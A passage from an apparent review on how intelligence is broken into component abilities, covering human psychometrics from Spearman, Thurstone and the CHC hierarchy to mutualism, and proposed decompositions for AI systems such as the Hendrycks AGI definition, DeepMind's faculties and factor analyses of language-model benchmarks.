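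Desai and colleagues also estimated that, among the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a scoring format raised the correlation between two benchmarks more than sharing a concept did, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. For instance, one multiple-choice test of refusal grouped with other multiple-choice tests instead of with the written tests of refusal. When the researchers divided the formats into just two groups, tests marked by a language model and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared.

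These figures are less conclusive than a full multitrait-multimethod matrix, because existing benchmarks don't test every concept by every method. Language models mark most of the refusal tests, so the effect of the marking is hard to separate from that of refusal itself. But the pattern resembles the imaginary table closely enough to be worrying, and it held for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

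A benchmark can also have the wrong label. In one question from BBQ, a widely used test of bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct response is that the question can't be answered. A biased model might say John, but so might a model that just reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, a difference of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23).

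*AI Psychometrics* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. It gave four language models, including GPT-4o, questionnaires on three constructs and applied a standard test, the Fornell–Larcker criterion. For each construct, the test takes the average share of variance the construct explains in its own questions. The square root of that share must be higher than the construct's correlation with any other. All four models passed. For GPT-4o, the square roots were between 0.88 and 0.93, and the highest correlation was 0.62. But every score came from a questionnaire, so the test couldn't show how much of the agreement was due to the method.

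None of these methods determines how strongly two aspects should correlate. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that researchers need a theory that predicts this before they look at the data. Such a theory might predict, for example, that reasoning correlates with working memory but not with social intelligence. The four aspects come from separate literatures, so no shared theory predicts whether completing and creating goals should correlate at 0.2 or 0.7. A tester who finds a correlation of 0.5 can check that it isn't due to her method or to a ratio, but she can't yet tell whether it is surprisingly high or low.

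## Decompositions of human intelligence from test correlations

Psychologists have been correlating people's scores on mental tests for more than a century, and nearly all the correlations are positive. Someone who is good at number puzzles will probably also know more words and remember longer lists than average. This pattern is called the positive manifold. In *On a measure of intelligence*, Richard Haier, the editor of a leading journal on intelligence, calls it "the most replicated finding in all of psychology". But psychologists still disagree about whether it shows that intelligence is one ability, several abilities or something else.

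### Spearman's single factor

Charles Spearman's 1904 paper *General Intelligence* compared schoolchildren's intelligence with how finely they could tell sensations apart. He tested three senses and had three people grade the children's intelligence, which gave nine correlations. If the two abilities were unrelated, about half of the correlations should have been negative, but all nine were positive. The lowest was 0.25 and the average was 0.38.

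Measurement errors make such correlations too low. Spearman corrected for this by dividing 0.38 by 0.64, his estimate of how closely repeated measurements agreed, which gave about 0.60. A second method gave 0.54, and he used the lower figure to be safe.

Spearman then distinguished two ways a correlation can arise. The correlated things may have a part in common, as when two men's fortunes rise and fall together because both own the same stock. Or the correlation may come from "a more complicated interaction of forces", as people supposed about sunspots and the weather. He thought this distinction superficial, but most of the later argument about intelligence has been over which of the two explains the positive manifold.

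Spearman's explanation was a single general factor, g, which contributes to every mental test, plus a factor specific to each test. This is the one-variable model described earlier for fitness, with g in place of F. It predicts that if four tests are split into two pairs, the product of the two pairs' correlations will be the same however the tests are paired, which researchers can check. Suppose the tests have loadings on g of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The first two should correlate at 0.72 and the last two at 0.42, which gives a product of 0.3024. Pairing the first with the third and the second with the fourth gives correlations of 0.63 and 0.48, and their product is also 0.3024 because it multiplies the same four loadings.

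Real tests rarely pass this check. For example, two of the four might both reward fast writing, which would raise the correlation between them. Still, g explains 40–60% of the variance in intelligence tests, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021). This figure describes differences between people, not how much of any one person's thinking is general.

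### Thurstone's primary abilities

The psychologist Louis Thurstone accepted that positive correlations justify talking about a common factor. But in his 1933 presidential address to the American Psychological Association, *The Vectors of Mind* (Thurstone, 1934), he objected to treating that factor as the only important one. He pointed out that a researcher can easily put together several sets of tests, each with its own single common factor. If she mixes tests from different sets, one factor no longer accounts for the correlations, and she has no statistical basis for choosing which set's factor to call g.

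Thurstone developed methods for finding several factors at once. For *Factorial Studies of Intelligence* (Thurstone and Thurstone, 1941), he and his wife Thelma gave sixty tests to 1,154 eighth-grade children in Chicago, over eleven one-hour sessions. They calculated 1,953 correlations for the 710 children who finished all the tests. They considered six "primary abilities" to be well established by this and earlier studies: verbal comprehension, word fluency, spatial ability, number, memory and inductive reasoning.

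Factor analysis can separate tests that someone judging by subject matter would probably group together. For example, two tests about synonyms loaded on different factors, verbal comprehension and word fluency. In one, children ticked the word that meant the same as a given word, and this test loaded 0.68 on comprehension and about 0.02 on fluency. In the other, they had to write three synonyms for easy adjectives, and this test loaded 0.51 on fluency and about −0.01 on comprehension.

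Other abilities were less clear. The Thurstones dropped deductive reasoning because it did not appear consistently across studies. Perceptual speed appeared in every set of tests, but the Thurstones had trouble separating it from everything else, possibly because they gave their tests to groups with a time limit. That would be a method effect like the ones in Campbell and Fiske's matrix.

The Thurstones also warned that a test doesn't measure the same ability in everyone. A timed vocabulary test might measure verbal comprehension in children but only reading speed in college graduates, who would all know the words. They did not regard their list of six primary abilities as final, and wrote that nobody knows how many there are.

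### Rotation

Spearman and Thurstone could describe the same correlations differently because factor analysis doesn't give a unique answer. Here are two sets of loadings for two imaginary tests.

| Test | Verbal factor | Spatial factor | General factor | Contrast factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.71 | −0.42 |
| Map reading | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.42 |

Each test can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its loadings on the first pair of factors. Turning the axes by 45 degrees, without moving the points, gives the loadings on the second pair. Vocabulary's new coordinates are (0.8 + 0.2)/√2 = 0.71 and (0.2 − 0.8)/√2 = −0.42.

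The predicted correlation between the two tests is the product of their loadings on each factor, summed over the factors. The verbal and spatial factors give 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, and the general and contrast factors give 0.50 − 0.18 = 0.32. Each pair of factors also explains 68% of the variance in each test.

In the first description, people have a verbal ability and a spatial ability, while in the second they have a general ability and also differ in whether they lean towards words or maps. Both descriptions fit any result equally well, so testing more people would not help us choose between them. Thurstone compared the choice to describing a moving particle, which a physicist may do with one arrow in the direction of motion or three arrows along the x, y and z axes. He thought the question of how many arrows there "really" are has no definite answer.

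The Thurstones chose their factors by turning the axes until each test loaded highly on as few factors as possible and close to zero on the rest, a pattern they called simple structure. In the table, the verbal and spatial factors come closer to this pattern. Simple structure makes factors easier to interpret, but it's a preference about how to describe the data, and it could mislead us if most mental tasks use many abilities at once.

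The rule also allows the factors to be correlated. The Thurstones' primary abilities were correlated, so the Thurstones could run a second factor analysis on the abilities instead of the tests. This produced a general factor, which they thought might be Spearman's g. Inductive reasoning was the ability most strongly related to it. This result narrowed the disagreement between the two sides, because intelligence could include both several abilities and a general factor above them.

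### The Cattell–Horn–Carroll hierarchy

John Carroll, another American psychologist, worked out this compromise in detail. In 1993 he published a reanalysis of more than 460 datasets. *Towards a Model of Valued Human Cognitive Abilities* lists 19 countries that supplied the data, of which only South Africa is in Africa. Carroll arranged abilities in three levels, which *Giftedness*, a 2026 review, describes as g at the top, eight broad abilities in the middle and more than 70 narrow ones at the bottom.

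Raymond Cattell proposed two of the broad abilities. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve new problems that depend little on prior knowledge, and crystallized intelligence is acquired knowledge such as vocabulary. Pothos and Widdows report that fluid ability declines with age while crystallized ability increases. These opposite trends are better evidence for two abilities than another correlation would be, because a single ability can't rise and fall at the same time.

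Psychologists usually combine Carroll's model with the work of Cattell and his student John Horn under the name Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, or CHC. It is the best-known classification of human mental abilities. Most major individually administered intelligence tests are based on it, and AI researchers have borrowed it for machines. But the name suggests more agreement than there was. McGrew (2023), in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, recalls that the test author Richard Woodcock arranged the label with Horn and Carroll in 1999 because two teams developing tests needed a common name for their similar models, and that Horn and Carroll were both soon annoyed by it.

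Cattell, Horn and Carroll disagreed about the top of the hierarchy. Horn thought g was only a statistical abstraction and didn't correspond to any ability in the brain. Carroll thought it might reflect something biological that makes some people process information faster and more efficiently, although he admitted it could be "merely a mathematical artifact". Cattell wanted several general capacities instead of a single g. McGrew, who worked with both Horn and Carroll for many years, recommends speaking of CHC theories in the plural.

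In 2003 McGrew and Carroll began analysing the scores of 1,618 people aged 14 to 19 on 46 tests, and McGrew completed the analysis in 2022. He found a large general factor (g), on which 35 of the 46 tests loaded at least 0.5. In a hierarchical version of the model, fluid intelligence loaded 0.83 on g and crystallized intelligence loaded 0.89, so the data did not support the popular idea that g is the same thing as fluid intelligence.

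McGrew concludes that Carroll's model is more accurate than Horn's. But Horn didn't dispute that one can extract a large general factor from test scores, only that the factor is a real ability, so finding it again doesn't answer his objection. Critics have also complained of circularity, since test authors used these theories to design the tests and then used the tests to confirm the theories. McGrew thinks this complaint is out of date, citing an analysis of six test batteries, with more than 3,900 people, that supported the CHC classification of 65 out of 66 tests.

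Most psychologists accept that g and a hierarchy describe the correlations well, according to *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g*, but what g means is still disputed. The middle of the hierarchy isn't settled either. A later version of CHC has 16 broad abilities, while *The inter-association between face processing, intelligence, and autistic-like nonverbal communication* describes a version with nine and notes that more can be added.

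The hierarchy also can't contain an ability that nobody tested. In nearly all these tests, an examiner sets a problem and the person solves it, so the tests measure how well people complete goals. Processing speed, one of Carroll's broad abilities, resembles efficiency in the use of time. Creating goals is mostly missing because test-takers rarely have to find a problem of their own. Factor analysis of these tests therefore can't show whether creating goals belongs on the list.

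### Three explanations without a general ability

A factor that represents a real cause should work like temperature, which affects every thermometer in a room, so that even several poor ones give similar readings. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) contrasts this with an economic index, which summarises how companies are doing but doesn't cause any of them to do well. Positive correlations between tests are compatible with g being either a cause or a summary, and psychologists have proposed at least three ways for them to arise without a general ability.

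Godfrey Thomson suggested the oldest in 1916. He supposed that the mind has a very large number of small elements, or "bonds", and that each test uses a sample of them. Suppose there are 100 bonds that vary independently from person to person, and one test uses a random 81 of them while another uses a random 64. On average, the tests share 51.84 bonds and their scores correlate at 51.84/√(81 × 64) = 0.72.

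Spearman's model predicts the same correlation for tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8. In general, a test that uses a share p of the bonds behaves as if it had a loading of √p on a general factor. Tests that use 81, 64, 49 and 36 bonds therefore reproduce the earlier example, including the equal products, even though nothing in this imaginary mind corresponds to g.

Conway and colleagues' two main criticisms of Thomson's model are that he never said what the bonds are and that random sampling doesn't explain why tests form groups, such as verbal and spatial ones. Their alternative is process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway developed from research on working memory, the ability to keep information in mind while using it. They propose that most tests require some general processes for controlling attention, such as ignoring distractions, and other processes specific to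 a type of material. In their theory, no process is involved in every test, so there is no general ability.

In their theory, a strong spatial process can make up for a weak one, but not for poor attention. Suppose Anna has a 90% chance of handling the attention part of any question and Ben has a 50% chance. Both have a 90% chance of handling the spatial part of a map question and the verbal part of a word question. Anna will get 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of both kinds of question right, and Ben will get 0.5 × 0.9 = 45%. Ben looks worse at maps and words, although he is as good as Anna at the spatial and verbal parts. Across many people who differ in attention like this, scores on the two tests would correlate.

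This explains the groups of tests better than Thomson did, but Conway and colleagues admit that they haven't yet specified which attention processes matter. When they reanalysed three earlier datasets, they also found a discrepancy between their simulation and a leading model of how these processes are organised. They blame this largely on methodological problems in the earlier studies.

Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed the third explanation, mutualism, in 2006. They borrowed it from ecology, where two species can each help the other to grow. A child who knows more words can follow more complicated arguments, and a child who reasons well can work out what new words mean. With two abilities, the growth of the first is

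change in x₁ = a x₁ (1 − x₁/K₁) + a c x₁ x₂ / K₁

where x₁ and x₂ are the current levels of the two abilities, K₁ is the level that the first would reach by itself, a is its speed of growth and c is how much the second ability helps it. The second ability follows the same kind of equation. Growth stops when x₁ = K₁ + c x₂.

Suppose c is 0.2, and a child would reach 10 in both reasoning and vocabulary if neither helped the other. With help, she reaches 12.5 in both. Another child would reach 10 in reasoning but only 6 in vocabulary without this help. With it, he reaches about 11.7 and 8.3. His reasoning ends up lower than hers because his weaker vocabulary helps it less. If the unaided levels, K₁ and K₂, are unrelated across children and vary equally, the final abilities correlate at 2c/(1 + c²), or about 0.38.

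Under mutualism, abilities help one another grow, so abilities that start out unrelated can become correlated. Van der Maas and colleagues showed that when all the abilities help one another equally, mutualism implies exactly the same correlations as a single factor with equal loadings.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

All of these explanations can produce the same correlations, so to tell them apart, researchers need to look at what happens when something changes. For example, the explanations suggest different effects of practising one skill.

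| Explanation | Why tests correlate | Effect of practising one skill |
|---|---|---|
| A causal g | One property affects every test | None on other tests, unless practice raises g itself |
| Bonds | Tests use some of the same bonds | Tests that share those bonds improve |
| Process overlap | Tests share attention processes | Many tests improve if the practice strengthens such a process |
| Mutualism | Abilities help one another grow | Other abilities improve gradually |

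Training one skill often does little to improve others. Mutualism can accommodate this because, as van der Maas and colleagues point out, their model needs only weak links between abilities, and some can even be negative. That makes the model harder to refute, because a small training effect is hard to distinguish from none.

Researchers can also follow people as they develop. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* tested 785 people aged 14 to 25 and retested 566 of them about a year and a half later. Those who began with better vocabulary made larger gains in reasoning, and vice versa. The mutualism model fitted these changes better than a model based on g. This is good evidence for mutualism, but the study wasn't an experiment. A good school might give its pupils a large vocabulary and also help their reasoning improve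 faster, even if neither ability affected the other.

Mutualism also seems to imply that abilities should be less closely related in small children, whose abilities have had little time to develop. Gilles Gignac, who helped write the definition of intelligence based on novel goals, objects that g is stable from about age three. Van der Maas and Kan replied that his main premise is wrong.

Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised other objections to sampling theories like Thomson's. Some very narrow tests have high loadings on g, although these theories imply that such tests use few bonds. Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards are similar tasks, but scores on them sometimes correlate only modestly. Brain damage can also destroy one specific skill and leave others intact, which would be surprising if every test drew on random bonds from all over the mind. These objections are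 stronger against random sampling than against process overlap theory, in which some processes are specific. Van der Maas and colleagues also doubt that all the evidence for the objections is reliable.

The best evidence for a causal g would be finding it in the brain, as a property that varies between people. If a treatment raised this property enough to increase g by one standard deviation, scores should rise by 0.9 standard deviations on a test with a g loading of 0.9, and by 0.6 on a test with a loading of 0.6. Candidates for this property have included processing speed, working memory and how well mitochondria function, but none has won general acceptance.

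Even a very clear g might not be something inside each person. Expensive cars tend to have better brakes, seats and engines than cheap ones, so a factor analysis of cars would find a general factor. We could call that factor "quality", but it isn't a component of any car. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* notes that the theory of general intelligence involves an inference from a pattern of differences between people to an ability within each person.

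The explanations could also all be partly right. Van der Maas and colleagues combined them in one model, in which abilities strengthen one another, some (such as working memory) have more influence than others, and most tests measure several abilities.

### What stability and prediction show

Estimates of g don't depend much on which tests the examiner picks, as long as the tests are varied. This gives defenders of g a good reply to Thurstone's worry that every set of tests has its own general factor. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that when researchers gave people several different batteries of tests, the g factors correlated above 0.95. *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014) reports more generally that a wide range of sensible batteries give very similar estimates.

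This is strong evidence that g is a reliable summary, but bonds could produce the same result. Suppose two batteries each contain 20 tests, and every test uses a random half of the 100 bonds. The total scores on the two batteries then correlate at about 0.95, because every bond contributes to about ten tests in each battery.

The other part of the reply is that g predicts things people care about. *Types of Intelligence and Academic Performance* combined 27 studies of 42,061 people and found a correlation of 0.37 between intelligence and academic performance. Estimates that correct for measurement error and for samples with a narrow range of ability can be higher, around 0.54.

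Estimates of the correlation between general ability and job performance have fallen. A well-known 1998 analysis put it at 0.51, and a 2022 reanalysis of twentieth-century data reduced this to 0.31. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) used only studies from the twenty-first century, with 40,740 people in 153 samples, and found a correlation of 0.16 before corrections and 0.22 after them.

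If general ability (g) and job performance both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.51 between them means that, of two workers picked at random, the one with more general ability does the job better about 67% of the time. With a correlation of 0.22, this falls to about 57%. The lower correlation is still useful to an employer with thousands of applicants, but it no longer makes g the obvious best predictor. SIOP's *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance* reports that structured interviews, which ask every applicant the same questions, may predict performance better.

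When test scores predict outcomes in people's lives, this is evidence that the tests measure something important, but it doesn't show that they measure a single ability. A credit score can predict whether someone will repay a loan, even though it combines income, debts and past behaviour. In Thomson's imaginary mind, performance in a job that used 30 of the 100 bonds would correlate at √0.3, or about 0.55, with the sum of all the bonds. An employer would therefore find g very useful for predicting performance, even though no single general ability existed.

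We also can't use prediction to decide what belongs to intelligence. PsyPost's *General intelligence and a strong work ethic are the best predictors* describes a study in which general ability and conscientiousness each helped predict college grades, but few people would conclude that conscientiousness is part of intelligence.

A better test is whether narrower abilities predict anything that g does not. In the college study, adding mathematical knowledge didn't improve predictions of average grades, and the researchers concluded that g dominates specific abilities. That is some evidence against treating mathematical knowledge as a separate aspect, at least for this purpose. But average grades combine many subjects, so a score that combines many abilities has an advantage in predicting them. Grades in a single subject, such as engineering drawing, would be a fairer test of spatial ability.

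### Gardner's and Sternberg's theories

The psychologist Howard Gardner proposes several largely independent intelligences, including linguistic, spatial, musical and interpersonal intelligence, instead of a single general one. Robert Sternberg divides intelligence into analytical, creative and practical abilities. Both theories include skills that school tests tend to ignore, which is probably one reason the theories appeal to teachers.

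The positive manifold is the main evidence against the independence of Gardner's intelligences. Linguistic and spatial abilities are both on his list, and CHC researchers find that they correlate positively. Carroll's broad abilities also include auditory perception, which is probably part of musical skill, and the speed of retrieving ideas from memory, which is probably part of creativity. These also correlate with g to varying degrees, though none of these correlations shows that the abilities are identical.

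The evidence is weaker for interpersonal and practical abilities because ordinary intelligence tests rarely measure them. Some researchers have proposed adding emotional intelligence to the CHC hierarchy as another broad ability, where it could be distinct from the other broad abilities but still correlated with them. Legg and Hutter reported in 2007 that psychologists considered Sternberg's three-part model outdated, and that Sternberg agreed.

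## Decompositions proposed for AI systems

AI researchers have borrowed lists of the aspects of intelligence from human psychology, derived them from correlations between models' test scores, or worked them out from what different tasks and agents require. The lists differ on which abilities count as separate.

### Lists borrowed from psychology

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It measures these abilities in ten domains adapted from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory of human abilities, each worth 10% of the total score. The two models tested got these percentages.

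| Domain (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models are now far behind the best ones, and the website of Hendrycks and colleagues lists no scores for newer models. The profile is still interesting because no ordinary person has one like it. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but none for questions like "What topic did we discuss yesterday with her?"

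The total depends on the weights. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system that scores 90% on speed and zero on memory storage. Its speed adds nine points to the total, but he doubts that a system that retains nothing between sessions can be called generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues largely agree. They write that a system with a total of 90% and no memory storage would have a form of amnesia, that other weights could be reasonable, and that people should report the whole profile.

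When domains have equal weights, the total also depends on how the list divides abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares the ten domains with a list of 16 broad human abilities, of which Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones. The human list has a single ability for storing and retrieving long-term memories, but Hendrycks and colleagues split it into two domains, so long-term memory counts for 20% of the total. If they had kept it as one of nine equal domains, GPT-5 would have scored 61% instead of 57%.

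The same theory can produce a very different score. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also draws on CHC but gives half the weight to sensory and motor ability. A model that had no body but was perfect at everything else would score 0.5 out of 1.

DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) draws on cognitive science more broadly. It lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions (including planning and self-control). It adds two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, which combine several of the others. Shane Legg, of Legg and Hutter's formula, co-wrote the paper.

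One proposal is to compare each system with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, and to report the percentage of people it outperforms on each of ten faculties. A system above the median on all ten is described as matching at least half of the sample, but hardly anyone is above the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. Human abilities are correlated, so the real figure would be higher, but such a system would still be far more evenly capable than a typical person.

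So far, the only profiles are of imaginary systems. Good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. When DeepMind introduced the framework, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public contest to build the missing tests.

The two lists both have ten entries, but they place many abilities differently.

| Ability | Hendrycks and colleagues | DeepMind |
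|---|---|---|
| Speed | A domain worth 10% | Outside the ten faculties |
| Mathematics | A domain worth 10% | Split between reasoning and problem solving |
| Understanding other minds | 2%, within reasoning | Within social cognition |
| Planning | 1%, within reasoning | Within executive functions |
| Knowing one's own limits | No domain | Within metacognition |

### Should human categories apply to machines?

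One reason to borrow a list of domains from psychology is that people are the only clear example of general intelligence, and psychologists have spent a century working out how to test them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* also points out that because psychologists fixed the domains in advance, a system can't pass by excelling at a convenient few.

But the CHC categories come from correlations between people's differing test scores, so they are little help in judging how much an ability matters when nearly everyone has it. For example, an ordinary intelligence test doesn't need to check whether an adult remembers meeting the examiner yesterday. Hendrycks and colleagues include questions like this, and GPT-5's failure on them is one of their most important findings.

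Some human tests also measure something different when a machine takes them. Repeating a long string of digits is hard for a person, but any computer can store a million of them. And machines have abilities that people lack. Burnell and colleagues mention that language models take in text directly, without seeing letters or hearing words. These researchers expect some human faculties to be irrelevant to machines, and consider their list a starting point.

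The two teams disagree about whether it matters how a machine does something. Human psychology separates working memory from long-term memory. Some models make up for poor long-term memory by keeping a huge amount of text, such as all the code for a program, in working memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "contortion" that hides a weakness, and argue that it fails when a task needs weeks of accumulated context. Burnell and colleagues think the division between short-term and long-term memory may be specific to brains, so they would test only how well a system keeps track of information over time. That test is enough for someone who only wants to know whether a system works, but the human distinction may still help predict where it will fail, because a workaround can break down on a longer task.

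Burnell and colleagues would also test the whole system with its built-in tools, and give the human participants the same tools. They admit that tools can change what a test measures. For example, a history quiz no longer tests a system's memory if the system can search the internet.

If human ability categories fit language models, models' scores on tests of the same ability should correlate. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) examined 12 tests chosen to represent four CHC abilities: fluid reasoning, mathematical knowledge, specialised knowledge, and reading and writing. A four-factor model failed, giving impossible negative variances for two of the abilities. A model with a general factor and one smaller factor, which combined specialised knowledge with reading and writing, fitted the scores much better.

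This is evidence against applying those four categories to these models, although the tests may partly explain the result. For example, Ilić and Gignac classified HellaSwag as a test of fluid reasoning, but it could just as easily be a test of common knowledge. Each question describes a scene, such as a woman trying to bathe a dog, and the model has to pick what happens next.

### Factors extracted from benchmark scores

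Researchers can run a factor analysis on models' scores to see which tests group together, instead of starting with human categories. Ryan Burnell led one of the first such studies before working on DeepMind's framework. The study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), found three factors, labelled comprehension, language modelling and reasoning.

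Their best evidence that these factors differ comes from instruction tuning, extra training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Models with this training tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at language modelling (−0.50). However, most of the language-modelling tests measured how well a model predicts the next piece of text, while the other tests mostly scored its answers, so the language-modelling factor may partly reflect the method of testing. The three-factor model also fitted the data poorly, scoring 0.70 on a common fit index for which Ilić and Gignac require at least 0.95.

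In 2024, Ruan and colleagues used a related method that, as Kearns describes it, compressed each model's benchmark scores into a few numbers and used those to predict its results on new tasks.

More recent studies have mostly found a single dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one across ten popular benchmarks, and David Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* found one across five.

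| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues (2023) | 29 | 27 | Three factors, explaining 82% of the variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor, 66%, and one smaller factor |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | One factor, 75% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | One component, 90% |

In people, the general factor explains 40–60% of the variance in test scores. Ilić and Gignac think part of the difference between models and people arises because their tests of models had a median of 300 questions, far more than tests of people can have, which makes the scores more reliable. The average correlation between their tests was 0.73, or 0.63 when they used only the shorter ones, compared with the 0.45 to 0.50 psychologists usually find in people. The tests were also less varied than a good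 human battery, and none measured spatial ability.

*From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) analyses individual questions instead of total scores. It again uses three factors, but different ones: quantitative reasoning, procedural common sense and resistance to misconceptions. Questions from one benchmark stand out in each factor, so the factors may partly reflect how each benchmark's creators write questions.

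The names of factors also depend on the researcher, so a reader who saw only the names would think the studies had found quite different abilities. Ilić and Gignac treat HellaSwag as a test of fluid reasoning, but it falls under comprehension in the 2023 study and is the main source of the procedural common sense factor in this study. TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, fell under reasoning in the 2023 study and is almost the only test in its factor in this one.

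### Models are not a sample from a population

Researchers can study only the language models that developers happened to build and release, and many of these are closely related. There is no wider population of models to sample at random, as a psychologist can sample the adults in a country.

Suppose a researcher tests 100 models, of which 50 are near-copies of a strong model and 50 are near-copies of a weak one. Any two tests on which the strong model does better will correlate almost perfectly, even if they have nothing else in common. Her 100 sets of scores contain little more information than two would. In the 2023 study, 17 of the 29 models came from two companies, OpenAI and Cohere.

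To address this problem, Ilić and Gignac reduced their sample from 3,862 models to 591, partly by removing models with similar scores or similar names. They note that there is no accepted rule for what counts as a distinct model. Their results were much the same when they kept 1,599 or 2,415 models, which is reassuring, but these samples could still contain many models derived from the same few originals.

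The general factor may also reflect model size. In Ilić and Gignac's data, it correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training. Kearns argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a stand-in for size. He built a statistical model in which size affects capabilities and capabilities affect scores, allowing for measurement error. It fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis and predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than the approach Ruan and colleagues used.

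This doesn't rule out a general ability. Larger models might do better because they have more of it. But size could also improve many separate skills at once, and a strong general factor would appear either way.

Shared training data could have the same effect. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and a model that has learned more of this text will do better on many tests. This resembles Thomson's theory that human tests use overlapping samples of many small "bonds". Developers also try to improve their models' scores on well-known benchmarks, so the developers that try hardest may do well on all of them.

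Another explanation for the general component is that newer models are usually better at everything. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer removed the average improvement over time from each benchmark, and the share of variance explained by the general component fell from 90% to 77%. When he grouped models by release date, the share was 92% for those released between March 2023 and March 2024 and 77% for those released in the following six months. He thinks the share fell between these periods because developers began to specialise. But he had only seven models from each period, and his statistical tests didn't confirm a second factor.

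Krakauer also reports that once he removed the general component, seven of the ten correlations between the five benchmarks became negative. He concludes that models gain one ability at the expense of another. But removing the general component would produce negative correlations even without such a trade-off. The five benchmarks count almost equally towards it, so removing it is very similar to subtracting each model's average from its five scores. The five remainders add up to zero, so when one is high the others must be low on average. If they vary equally, their average correlation must be −0.25, which is close to the −0.24 Krakauer found.

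After this subtraction, competition mathematics and graduate-level science still correlated at 0.59, so they may share something that the other benchmarks lack.

### Rating tasks and agents

Zhou and colleagues (2025) start from the tasks instead of the models, and propose general scales for rating how much of each ability a task demands. Suppose a legal question needs level 4 knowledge and level 1 reasoning, while a logic puzzle needs level 1 knowledge and level 4 reasoning. A model that can handle level 5 knowledge but only level 2 reasoning should answer the legal question and fail the puzzle. With these scales, a tester could rate a new task and predict the result before any model has tried it, whereas a factor analysis can't place a test until many models have taken it.

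The ratings are useful only if different raters agree and the predictions are accurate. METR's time horizons rely on a single demand, how long a task takes people, which leaves much of the difference between individual tasks unexplained. Rating more demands might explain more of it. But adding scales nearly always improves the fit to old results, so the scales should be tested on tasks that weren't used to build them.

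Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate agents instead of tasks. They describe AI agents as systems that can carry out increasingly complex and impactful actions towards goals, in many domains, with limited outside control. Each part of this description matches one of their four dimensions: goal complexity, efficacy, generality and autonomy. They adapted their levels of autonomy from a scale for self-driving cars. At the lowest level, a system can act only as its user dictates.

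The profiles cover four systems: the Go program AlphaGo, a Waymo self-driving car, ChatGPT-3.5, and Claude 3.5 with tools. They help compare the systems because the car acts on the world with little supervision but has a narrow job, while ChatGPT-3.5 can discuss almost anything but only produces text.

The profiles are for deciding how to govern agents, and they don't measure intelligence very well. If a company starts requiring a person to approve every action its agent takes, the agent loses autonomy but doesn't become less intelligent. Efficacy has a similar problem, since giving an agent control of a factory greatly increases its effect on the world without making it more intelligent.

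Other researchers want to measure how a system tends to behave. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) proposes a profile that includes whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy and how easily users can talk it into mistakes. Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind agree that such tendencies matter but keep them separate from the cognitive faculties.

### The four aspects in these lists

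| List | Completing goals | Creating goals | Self-replication | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Yes, through set tasks | No | No | Speed only |
| Burnell and colleagues (DeepMind) | Yes | In part | No | Speed, measured separately |
| Factor studies | Yes, through benchmarks | No | No | No |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Yes | In part, through autonomy | No | No |

All the lists cover completing goals, but in different ways. Hendrycks and colleagues mostly set short tests that each measure one ability. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that their definition excludes acting autonomously and leaves unclear whether succeeding only when prompted is enough. A system could score very well on their tests and still be poor at month-long projects.

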